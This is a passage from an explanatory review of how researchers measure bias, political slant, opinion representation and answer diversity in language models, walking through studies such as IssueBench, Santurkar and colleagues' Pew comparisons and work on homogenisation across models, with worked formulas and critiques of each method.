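One objection to these results is that some associations reflect real frequencies, so the 45 harmful associations cannot all be counted as errors. Poor people do have less schooling on average, and a writer who knows this will make more poor characters leave school early. The panel's answers support the objection. Most raters thought that 26 of the 50 associations rated most harmful were common in real life and that 18 were not, with no clear majority view on the other six. Some of the 26, such as the link between poor health and disability, are close to being true by definition.

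However, opinions about what is common can differ from actual statistics, and a model can exaggerate even a true association. A model that makes every nurse a woman, for instance, exaggerates a strong tendency. Lift can't detect this because it only compares the model's stories with one another. An auditor would need to compare shares in the stories, such as the share of nurses who are women, with the real shares in a named country. *StereoTales* doesn't do this.

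The defence that a model's output accurately reflects average differences between groups is weaker when the model judges an individual. Two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name contain the same evidence of ability, even if the groups those names suggest differ on average. Likewise, a tenant's sentence that means the same in Pidgin and standard English gives the model the same evidence in either. GAMA-Bench is a harder case because some of its scenarios involve physical coercion, and men's violence towards women causes more serious injuries on average than women's violence towards men. That difference could justify a more urgent safety warning, but not judging a man more harshly than a woman for spending a couple's shared money.

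### Whether a test measures what it claims

The other objection is to the tests themselves. In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never defined the word or explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, and to whom. A 2021 paper by Blodgett and another group examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences. Le Jeune and colleagues summarise that paper as showing that many widely used datasets lack a precise definition of what they measure and contain ambiguous or unrealistic examples. If one sentence of a pair is stereotyped and the other is odd, a model may score the first higher because it is better English.

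More recent tests avoid some of these faults but have others. *StereoTales* uses ordinary prose, but unlike most requests for a story, its prompts explicitly ask for details about class, religion and origin. It therefore shows which stereotypes a model uses when it has to fill in a character's background, and may overstate how often users meet them. The Reddit test uses a task that people give to chatbots, but it reduces the answer to a single verdict, whereas someone who asks for advice usually gets several paragraphs.

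An auditor can limit the problem by starting from the product. For a tenant-screening tool, the relevant output is the decision about who gets a viewing, and the test should use the tool's real instructions, typical applications and the dialects its applicants write in. If the adjective scores from the Dalhousie method predicted which applicants the tool turned down, auditors would have good reason to use them as an early warning. Otherwise, a landlord could learn little from them about whether the tool was fair.

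## Measuring whose opinions and values a model expresses

A model can treat every applicant alike and still express one group's opinions more often than another's. People disagree about whether abortion is justifiable, for example, so whatever a model writes about it will be closer to some people's views than to others'. Researchers measure this by asking models questions from opinion polls and comparing their answers with people's.

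### From a poll question to a score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. They gave a model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They excluded the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They compared this distribution with the answers of the whole public and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, an auditor can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

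Suppose a poll asks whether the government spends too little, about the right amount or too much on public transport (the figures are invented).

| | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Santurkar and colleagues used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. To turn group A's answers into the model's, 10% of people move from "too much" to "about right" and 30% from "about right" to "too little", so the distance is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. For group B, it is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The score for a question with *N* options is

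alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

which gives 0.80 for group A and 0.40 for group B. The published scores are averages over many questions.

A second model that split its answers 40/30/30 would score 0.80 with both groups. A model that exaggerates group A's opinion can therefore get the same score for that group as one that understates it, and an auditor has to look at the distributions to tell which it is.

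### The studies that set the pattern

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. The table gives scores for how closely three OpenAI models matched the opinions of Americans with different political views. The first two are base models, and the third was post-trained with human feedback.

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
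| ada | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| davinci | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, matched every group less well than the base models did, but the drop was largest for conservatives, so liberals became the closer match. The final gap between liberals and the very conservative is 0.06, which on a four-option question is less than a fifth of the distance between adjacent options. The match fell overall because text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 99%, including approval of Joe Biden, and no large group of people is that united. Ada, a small and weak model, may have scored high only because it spread its probability evenly, since an even spread is never very far from the answers of a divided public.

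All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI had reported that almost none of InstructGPT's raters were over 65, which fits the result for age. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved its match with that group, but the gaps between groups remained.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

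A model's answers can differ greatly even from those of the country they most resemble. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. Asking the model to answer as a Russian could also turn an underestimate into an overestimate. By default, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% for both Americans and Russians. When asked to answer as a Russian, it did so 73.9% of the time.

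In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model each World Values Survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the model's resemblance to a nation fell as that nation's cultural distance from the United States rose (r = −0.70). Atari and colleagues call the favoured populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The model's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly with national income and human development (0.85 for both), so the data can't show whether culture or wealth matters more. On some combinations of questions, the model was unlike every nation in the survey.

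### Whether newer models give the same result

Later studies have also found this Western lean. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that eight models aligned best with opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and poorly with opinion in countries such as Myanmar and Egypt. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model about civic and moral issues in several languages. Its answers varied with the language but still matched WEIRD countries best.

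These studies report different results on how much the language of the prompt helps. Durmus and colleagues found that questions in Russian still produced answers closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that changing the language helped in more than 82% of 240 cases. Both findings can be right, because an answer can move towards Russian opinion and still be closer to American opinion.

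The most careful replication is *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026). It put ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries on two scales, one from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese ones, were all in the self-expressive half.

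Nguyen and Ahmad then asked how precisely anyone can place a single model. For each model and question, they measured how much the answer varied between identical runs (σ_seed) and between 30 wordings of the instructions (σ_prompt), and compared this with how much the 12 models differed from one another (σ_culture):

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs. A friendlier or more combative tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries there, but hardly moved one Qwen model.

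A ranking of models by culture is therefore unreliable. This doesn't cast doubt on the general Western lean, because the signal in this formula is the difference between models. If all 12 gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even if every model was clearly far from Pakistan, for example. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a larger total than the usual formula for independent errors, so 49 is probably an overcount. Nine of the 12 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the most recent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the study can't show how the models of autumn 2026 behave.

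### How the format changes the answer

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that presents 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and offers four degrees of agreement but no neutral option. In ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave models this test, researchers had told the models to pick an option. Without that instruction, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 contained arguments for both sides.

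Small changes in wording affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement shifted its position on the quiz's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral-7B did so on 23. No statement switched the other way. This suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages models to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

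Even so, both models stayed in the quiz's left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice version. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz on similar grounds, citing work by David Rozado in which different tests agreed on the direction of a model's slant. The quiz is therefore more reliable for finding the direction of a model's slant than for finding its exact coordinates.

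Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found the same instability in comparisons of cultures. They asked five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

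They also re-examined a well-known result from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When given four options, none of them neutral, GPT-4o again appeared to prefer some countries. When a fifth option for no preference was added, it chose that option in every comparison. A user would probably see the neutral answer, but that answer doesn't prove that GPT-4o values lives equally across nationalities. A product that makes the model rank people, with no option to call them equal, might still use the preference that the forced choice revealed.

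Khan and colleagues' test of whether models can imitate a country is weaker, because it seems to compare a model's single choices with national averages. Models told to answer as people from a given country were 1.9 to 6.1 times as far from human answers as the countries were from one another, depending on the prompt. But if half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, every citizen is far from the average, and a model that imitated one of them perfectly would be too.

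### Tests that let the model write

Many more people ask a chatbot to write something than give it a multiple-choice questionnaire. One way to make a poll more like ordinary use is to interview the model, then sort its replies into the poll's categories. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses a language model to sort the replies, and its classifications agreed moderately well with an expert's (a kappa of 0.66).

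For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started instead from real conversations with chatbots, from which they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about…". Combining every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts. They used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models from late 2024, and another model labelled each response as for, against, balanced or a refusal.

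With neutral prompts, GPT-4o-mini had a consistent stance on 180 of the 212 issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on each issue fell into the same category. That category was balanced or neutral on 69 issues, including the ethics of abortion, and for or against on the other 111. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but the model also regularly favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree. Models from different companies took very similar positions. They differed most on Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was less critical than the others.

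A stance label doesn't show which considerations a text contains. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, try to find these without choosing categories in advance. They use book reviews because readers' opinions of a novel vary and plenty of human reviews exist. Their method has four steps:

1. Split 1,000 human reviews of a book into sentences and convert each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning.
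2. Group similar sentences into "aspects", such as complaints about how long the author takes to write a book.
3. Describe each review by how many of its sentences fall under each aspect, then group similar reviews into five "perspectives".
4. Assign reviews written by a model to the same groups and count how many of the groups appear.

When each prompt gave Gemini 2.5 a different persona, its reviews covered 97.9% of the aspects in human reviews but only 33.8% of the perspectives. GPT-4.1 covered fewer aspects (65.5%) but more perspectives (50.4%). New human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Majer and colleagues conclude that models can mention nearly everything readers mention without combining it the way readers do.

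The result for perspectives needs checking before anyone relies on it. The third step counts sentences, so a long review and a short one that make the same points in the same proportions can land in different groups. If human reviews vary greatly in length and a model's do not, some of the perspectives that seem to be missing from the model's reviews may only be differences in length. Repeating the grouping with proportions instead of counts would show whether this is the case.

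### Political slant

Most tests of instruction-following models find that they lean left of centre by default. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several, including Rozado's tests of 24 models on eleven questionnaires and a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 statements on which every frontier model scored left of centre. Developers have a commercial reason to care, since a US order of July 2025 requires models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral.

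*IssueBench* gives the most realistic evidence. For 20 of its issues, it compares the models' texts with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on a political website. The score for each issue is the share in favour minus the share against, from −1 to 1. The models' scores were closer to those of Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models' texts tended to oppose it (about −0.5).

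This measure can exaggerate how extreme a model is, because a model that always writes mildly favourable text scores 1, the same as a population with no opponents. The voters were volunteers, and *IssueBench* doesn't claim that the 20 issues represent American politics. It also doesn't establish why models lean as they do. They may favour same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to be fair and kind, without any partisan aim, but a user who disagrees would still receive the same text.

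In more recent tests, most models still lean liberal, but not on every task. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns and scored models from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much between the 20 scenarios that this average isn't significantly different from zero.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested models on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and on real Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and steadily less with parties further to the right. On the referenda, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83 to 94% of proposals, both progressive and conservative. Barmettler interprets this as caution about change. The no votes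 may also account for some of the apparent centrism, because centre parties oppose many of the initiatives that the left and the right put to a vote. Changing the language altered half of one Mistral model's answers, but only 2% of GPT-5.4's.

Users' judgements agree with the questionnaire results. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant on average, most strongly in OpenAI's models. Asking the models for a neutral answer reduced the perceived slant. Partisans often see balanced text as hostile to their side, which could explain the Republicans' ratings but not the Democrats'. The ratings don't show whether the answers were accurate.

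The companies have also built their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting an opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and that emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced neutrality more than emotionally charged conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics.

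Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in each pair asked for help from the left's point of view and the other from the right's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful.

| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
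| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic was testing its own products and using one of them as the grader, although its products did not rank first. The high scores are consistent with the studies that find a slant, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides when users request them and still favour one side when a user just asks for an essay on the topic. In *IssueBench*, which covers both situations, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 79% of issues when asked to and consistently negative ones on 93%, yet it still took a side by default on about half of them.

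### Who is under-represented

Researchers and commentators have described conservatives, religious people, minorities and non-Western publics as under-represented. The evidence for these descriptions differs in kind and strength.

| Group | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | OpenAI's post-trained models matched liberals better in the work of Santurkar and colleagues; models' texts were closer to Democrats' positions in *IssueBench* | Base models matched moderates best, and the lean did not carry over to referenda in Barmettler |
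| Religious people | All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested matched frequent worshippers and Mormons poorly | The models are obsolete, and some generally liberal ones were closest to conservatives on religion |
| Minorities | OpenAI's post-trained models matched Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists less well; corpus filters remove some minority dialects and words for sexual minorities more often | A poll of a few thousand people includes few members of a small group, and filtering shows a loss of text, not of opinions |
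| Non-Western publics | Durmus and colleagues, Atari and colleagues and Nguyen and Ahmad all found a Western lean with different models | Most comparisons use national averages, which hide disagreement within a country |

The evidence on non-Western publics is the strongest because it covers several surveys and models from several countries. The four descriptions overlap, however. The ten questions on Nguyen and Ahmad's map include whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, how important God is and how proud people are of their nation. American conservatives and liberals disagree about the same things. A model that gives liberal answers to these questions will look Western on a world map, left-leaning in an American poll and secular compared with a religious congregation, so an auditor who adds up these findings may count the same pattern three times.

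The groups can diverge again on economic questions. The earlier finding that reward models came closest to the opinions of less educated Southerners and people on low incomes is a reason not to assume that a single elite's opinions always prevail.

Telling a model to speak for a country may not make it express that country's values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of most value scales, whereas the countries' real scores were spread out. A country with average values then appears well represented because the model gives every country average values.

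### Three kinds of pluralism

Judging a model by any of these scores assumes that it should resemble some population, but a developer may want something else. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways a model can represent many views.

**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

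**Steerable pluralism** means faithfully answering from a particular perspective, such as a religion or a school of philosophy, when a user asks for it.

**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a stated population does:

P(model gives answer y) = share of the population that gives answer y

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close its centre to cars, 30% want to keep it open and 10% want to close it only at weekends. An Overton answer explains all three positions. If a shopkeeper asks for the best case for keeping the centre open, a steerable model makes only that case. A distributional model recommends full closure in 60% of conversations, no closure in 30% and weekend closure in 10%.

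No single answer can do all of this. An answer that explains every position doesn't give the shopkeeper the one they asked for, and an answer that argues for one position leaves out the others. Distributional pluralism concerns how often each answer appears, so a single answer can't show it. A model that always explained all three positions would also fail to achieve it, because each resident gives only one. But the same model could behave in each of these ways at different times if the prompt made clear which was wanted.

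The choice depends on the use. A researcher who wants to try out a poll on simulated voters needs the right distribution. That distribution would serve people asking for advice badly, because one user in ten would hear only about weekend closure and never learn why. For advice, Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton kind, but they warn that it can create false balance if the window is too wide, and someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Steering can produce stereotypes, as the "Russian" answers about unmarried couples showed. The distributional kind repeats harmful opinions if enough people hold them, and a product with users all over the world has no obvious population to match.

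Opinion polls of models measure distributional pluralism, which is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of opinion in a population. A chatbot can therefore score badly for presenting several views on a question, even when its users need that. When Röttger and colleagues didn't force models to choose an option, many of the answers their test had to treat as invalid were attempts to present both sides.

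Checking such answers is harder than scoring a poll, because the auditor first has to identify the distinct views in a text. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do that, using 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics and five rewordings of each opinion. The models tended to count too many viewpoints. An auditor who used one as a grader could therefore credit a chatbot with balance when it had made the same point twice.

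## Measuring how far answers narrow

A chatbot can present both sides of a question fairly and still give the same two arguments to everyone who asks. To detect this, an auditor has to collect many answers, count the distinct points in them and compare that count with one from another source, such as web pages, people or an earlier version of the model.

### From thousands of claims to one number

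Suppose a model makes four different claims about a topic. If it makes one of them almost every time, most users will never see the other three, so a simple count overstates the variety. Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places, takes the shares into account:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that make point *i*. The expression in brackets is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. Four equally common points score 4, while shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5% score about 1.8, slightly less than two equally common points would. Because the formula takes the exponential of the entropy, a score twice as high corresponds to twice as many equally common points.

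The score also depends on how much text the auditor collects. A thousand claims may include nearly everything that a repetitive model produces on a topic, but miss most of the rare claims of a more varied one. Samples of equal size would therefore understate the difference between the two. Ecologists avoid this by comparing samples at equal coverage. Coverage is the chance that the next claim from a source would repeat a point already in the sample, and a standard estimate of it is

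coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

where *n* is the number of claims, f₁ the number of points that appear once and f₂ the number that appear twice. In a large sample the last factor is usually close to 1. If 200 points in a sample of 1,000 claims appear only once, coverage is about 80%. If another model's sample has 500 such points, its coverage is about 50%. The auditor then removes claims at random from the first sample until its coverage is also 50%, and compares the scores only after that.

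### Twenty-seven models and a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues used this method on 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Their 155 topics were 30 general ones, such as nuclear weapons, and 125 people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay, once without sources and once with passages from web pages. A Llama model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a smaller model counted two claims as the same only if each implied the other. For comparison, the researchers collected the top 40 Google results for each topic's name.

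| Source | Average Hill-Shannon score |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Diversity generally rose with newer releases of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models, but not with newer releases of Qwen. GPT-5's diversity score was more than five times GPT-4o's, but the search results were still at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's answers. The true gap could be larger, because the search samples had much lower coverage than the models' samples, and sampling more pages would have added more new points.

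The method also sometimes counts one point as two, which works in the opposite direction. In a check of the grouping, about 14% of the ungrouped claims belonged with an existing group. This probably happens more often with web pages, because their many authors word the same fact differently, so some of the 18.7% may be variety of wording. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap between search and a typical model answering from memory, which scored less than a third as high.

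Retrieval raised a typical model's score by about 70%. Models with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, while models with 27 billion or more scored about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. Errors could also contribute, because small models make more mistakes, there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and this method counts false claims the same as true ones. Checking a sample of the claims for accuracy would show how much of the difference is useful variety.

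However, errors do not explain the rise over time well, because newer models generally make fewer of them. The rise is good evidence against the view that models can only become more uniform, though the measurements end with GPT-5 and do not cover the models of 2026.

### Whose knowledge the claims contain

The gain from retrieval was largest for general topics and for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. It was also larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). All the searches used Google's US region, so a search from Addis Ababa might have given the models more varied material about Ethiopia.

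Wright and colleagues also compared the claims that models made from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the claims covered a significantly wider range of points from the English articles than from the local ones, and the reverse was true for none. The prompts were in English, so the result applies to English-speaking users, and longer English articles would also contain more points to match. But a reader who asks in English about an event in another country is likely to get the version found in English sources.

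A higher diversity score does not guarantee that less common views survive. In an invented example, the shares of a model's four claims change from 85, 5, 5 and 5% to 34, 33, 33 and 0%. The score rises from 1.8 to 3.0 although one claim has disappeared. If that claim was the only one from a marginalised perspective, the model no longer represents that perspective, even though its answers have become more diverse. An auditor therefore has to check which claims or topics a model has lost as well as how many remain.

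### Which solutions disappear in post-training

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) tracked individual topics through post-training. In each of eight families of open models, the researchers compared a base model with a post-trained version of similar size and a larger post-trained one. They asked the models for a one-sentence description of the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each one 50 times. A language model extracted the key terms from each answer, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand and partly automatically, by similarity of meaning. In a manual check, nearly nine in ten of the automatic assignments were right.

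The base models gave the most varied answers, and the larger post-trained models gave the least varied. Post-training made renewable energy and energy efficiency much more common in the answers, and made nuclear energy, political and social change, and alternative economic systems rarer. One base model's answer called for a social transformation based on economic justice, while its post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

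As with the verdicts on the Reddit quarrels, the size of these changes is easy to misread because they are changes in odds. For renewable energy in the larger post-trained models, the log-odds rose by 3.8, which multiplies the odds by e³·⁸, or about 45. How much this changes the share of answers that mention the topic depends on the starting share. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as about 45 times more likely to appear, but a topic that started in 10% of answers would then appear in 450% of them, which is impossible.

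| Share of base-model answers | Share after multiplying the odds by 45 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% |

When a topic becomes rarer, the change in its odds is closer to the change in its probability. The log-odds of nuclear energy fell by about 2, which divides its odds by roughly seven. A topic that started at 10% would fall to 1.5%, almost a sevenfold drop, but one that started at 50% would fall to 12%, about a fourfold drop.

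Post-training may not be the only cause of these changes, because the two kinds of model received different prompts. The base models completed a first-person sentence about what they would write, while the post-trained models received a direct instruction. A first-person opening may lead to more personal and political answers. Giving the post-trained models both prompts would show how much the wording affects their answers.

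All the prompts also asked for a "concrete" approach, action, pathway or solution. One post-trained Olmo model took this literally and recommended a reinforced concrete building. Even in its ordinary sense, the word favours answers such as wind farms over answers such as a change in political will. The base models' prompts also contained the word, but it may have affected the post-trained models more because they follow instructions more closely. The topic labels also need some care because the most common terms under "alternative economic system" include green finance and basic income, which existing economies can accommodate.

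Peter and colleagues also tested four low-cost models from leading developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. These models mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing more often than the earlier post-trained models did, so post-training does not inevitably remove nuclear energy from a model's answers. They still almost never mentioned alternative economic systems or political change.

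The same method gave similar results for poverty and homelessness, where the researchers compared base models only with the larger post-trained ones. The average distance in meaning between key terms, which is 0 for identical terms, fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The next table applies the published changes in log-odds to topics assumed to appear in 10% of base-model answers.

| Topic | Change in log-odds | New share if it started at 10% |
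|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | +3.3 | 75% |
| Reskilling | +2.4 | 55% |
| Reform of landlordism | −3.1 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.4% |

Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as a preference for technical fixes over social change. The poverty results fit that description less well, because a universal basic income would be a major political reform. In both areas, a few popular proposals displaced others. How much this matters depends on the question, because an answer can't cover ten solutions if the user asks for one sentence about the best one.

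### What reasoning and specialisation changed

Peter and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the lost variety. In one, they asked the four low-cost models for 15 ideas, told them to make the ideas bolder and more distinct, and then repeated the original question. This reduced the near-automatic mentions of renewable energy and brought back a few mentions of political and economic change. For most wordings of the question, however, political and economic change remained almost absent, and clean transport became less common. Repeating the original question may have undone much of the effect, because it again asked for the single best solution in one sentence.

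They also tested ClimateGPT, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for climate questions. Its answers were more varied than those of the general post-trained models, and its topics were closest to those of the base models, but it also rarely mentioned alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires specialisation and that society should rely on many specialised models instead of a few general ones. A single model is weak evidence for this. ClimateGPT also differs from the others in its base model, its size and the rest of its post-training, any of which could have kept its answers varied. Comparing general and specialised versions of the same model, in several subjects, would test the idea properly.

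### How similar different models are

Switching between models would help users little if all the models gave the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, with 50 answers per model to each request. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

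cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise the same phone case. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, which is less surprising because one company makes both.

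Jiang and colleagues gave one reference point for these scores, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Almost any two answers to the same request would exceed that, since they at least share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of answer pairs in one of the original tests. Models still repeat themselves, but the original comparison made the effect look larger than it is.

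Schaeffer and colleagues' other correction shows more repetition than Jiang and colleagues reported. The original team had asked for a metaphor about time and described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 of the original answers. It labelled 90.2% as using the river and 3.3% as using weaving. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without answers from people, nobody can tell whether the models exaggerate a human habit or reproduce it.

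Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 open models 390 requests, in 13 languages, that volunteers had already answered.

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Different models' answers resembled one another more than different people's did, in every language except Basque. Using different models still closed about half of the gap in variety between a single model and different people. The human sample is small, with about three answers per request, and the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. When Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters, the gap between a single model and people stayed almost the same. They don't report that check for pairs of different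 models, so the evidence for similarity across models is somewhat weaker.

These similarity scores do not measure the variety of claims. When Wright and colleagues calculated them for their data, most of the improvement over time disappeared, although GPT-5 still stood out. They point out that the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 to its own denial. Similarity is therefore a poor measure of how many facts a reader can learn, but it is useful for detecting repeated style and phrasing.

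### One model and many employers

Repetition has more serious consequences when organisations use a model to decide whom to hire or lend to. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 3% of people who apply to all five are rejected by all five (½⁵). If the employers use the same model with the same instructions, they all reject the same half. Each employer still rejects 50%, so an auditor checking one employer at a time would not notice the difference.

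Researchers call this reliance on a shared system algorithmic monoculture. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of its effect on individuals:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if decisions were independent

The ratio is about 16 in the example (50% divided by 3.1%). In the experiments, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. The effect of sharing a foundation model varied with how the developer adapted it to each task, so two employers that rent the same model may make quite different decisions. A high ratio can also have a legitimate cause. For example, every hospital will turn down a surgeon without a licence. The auditor therefore has to look at people who met the requirements but were rejected everywhere.

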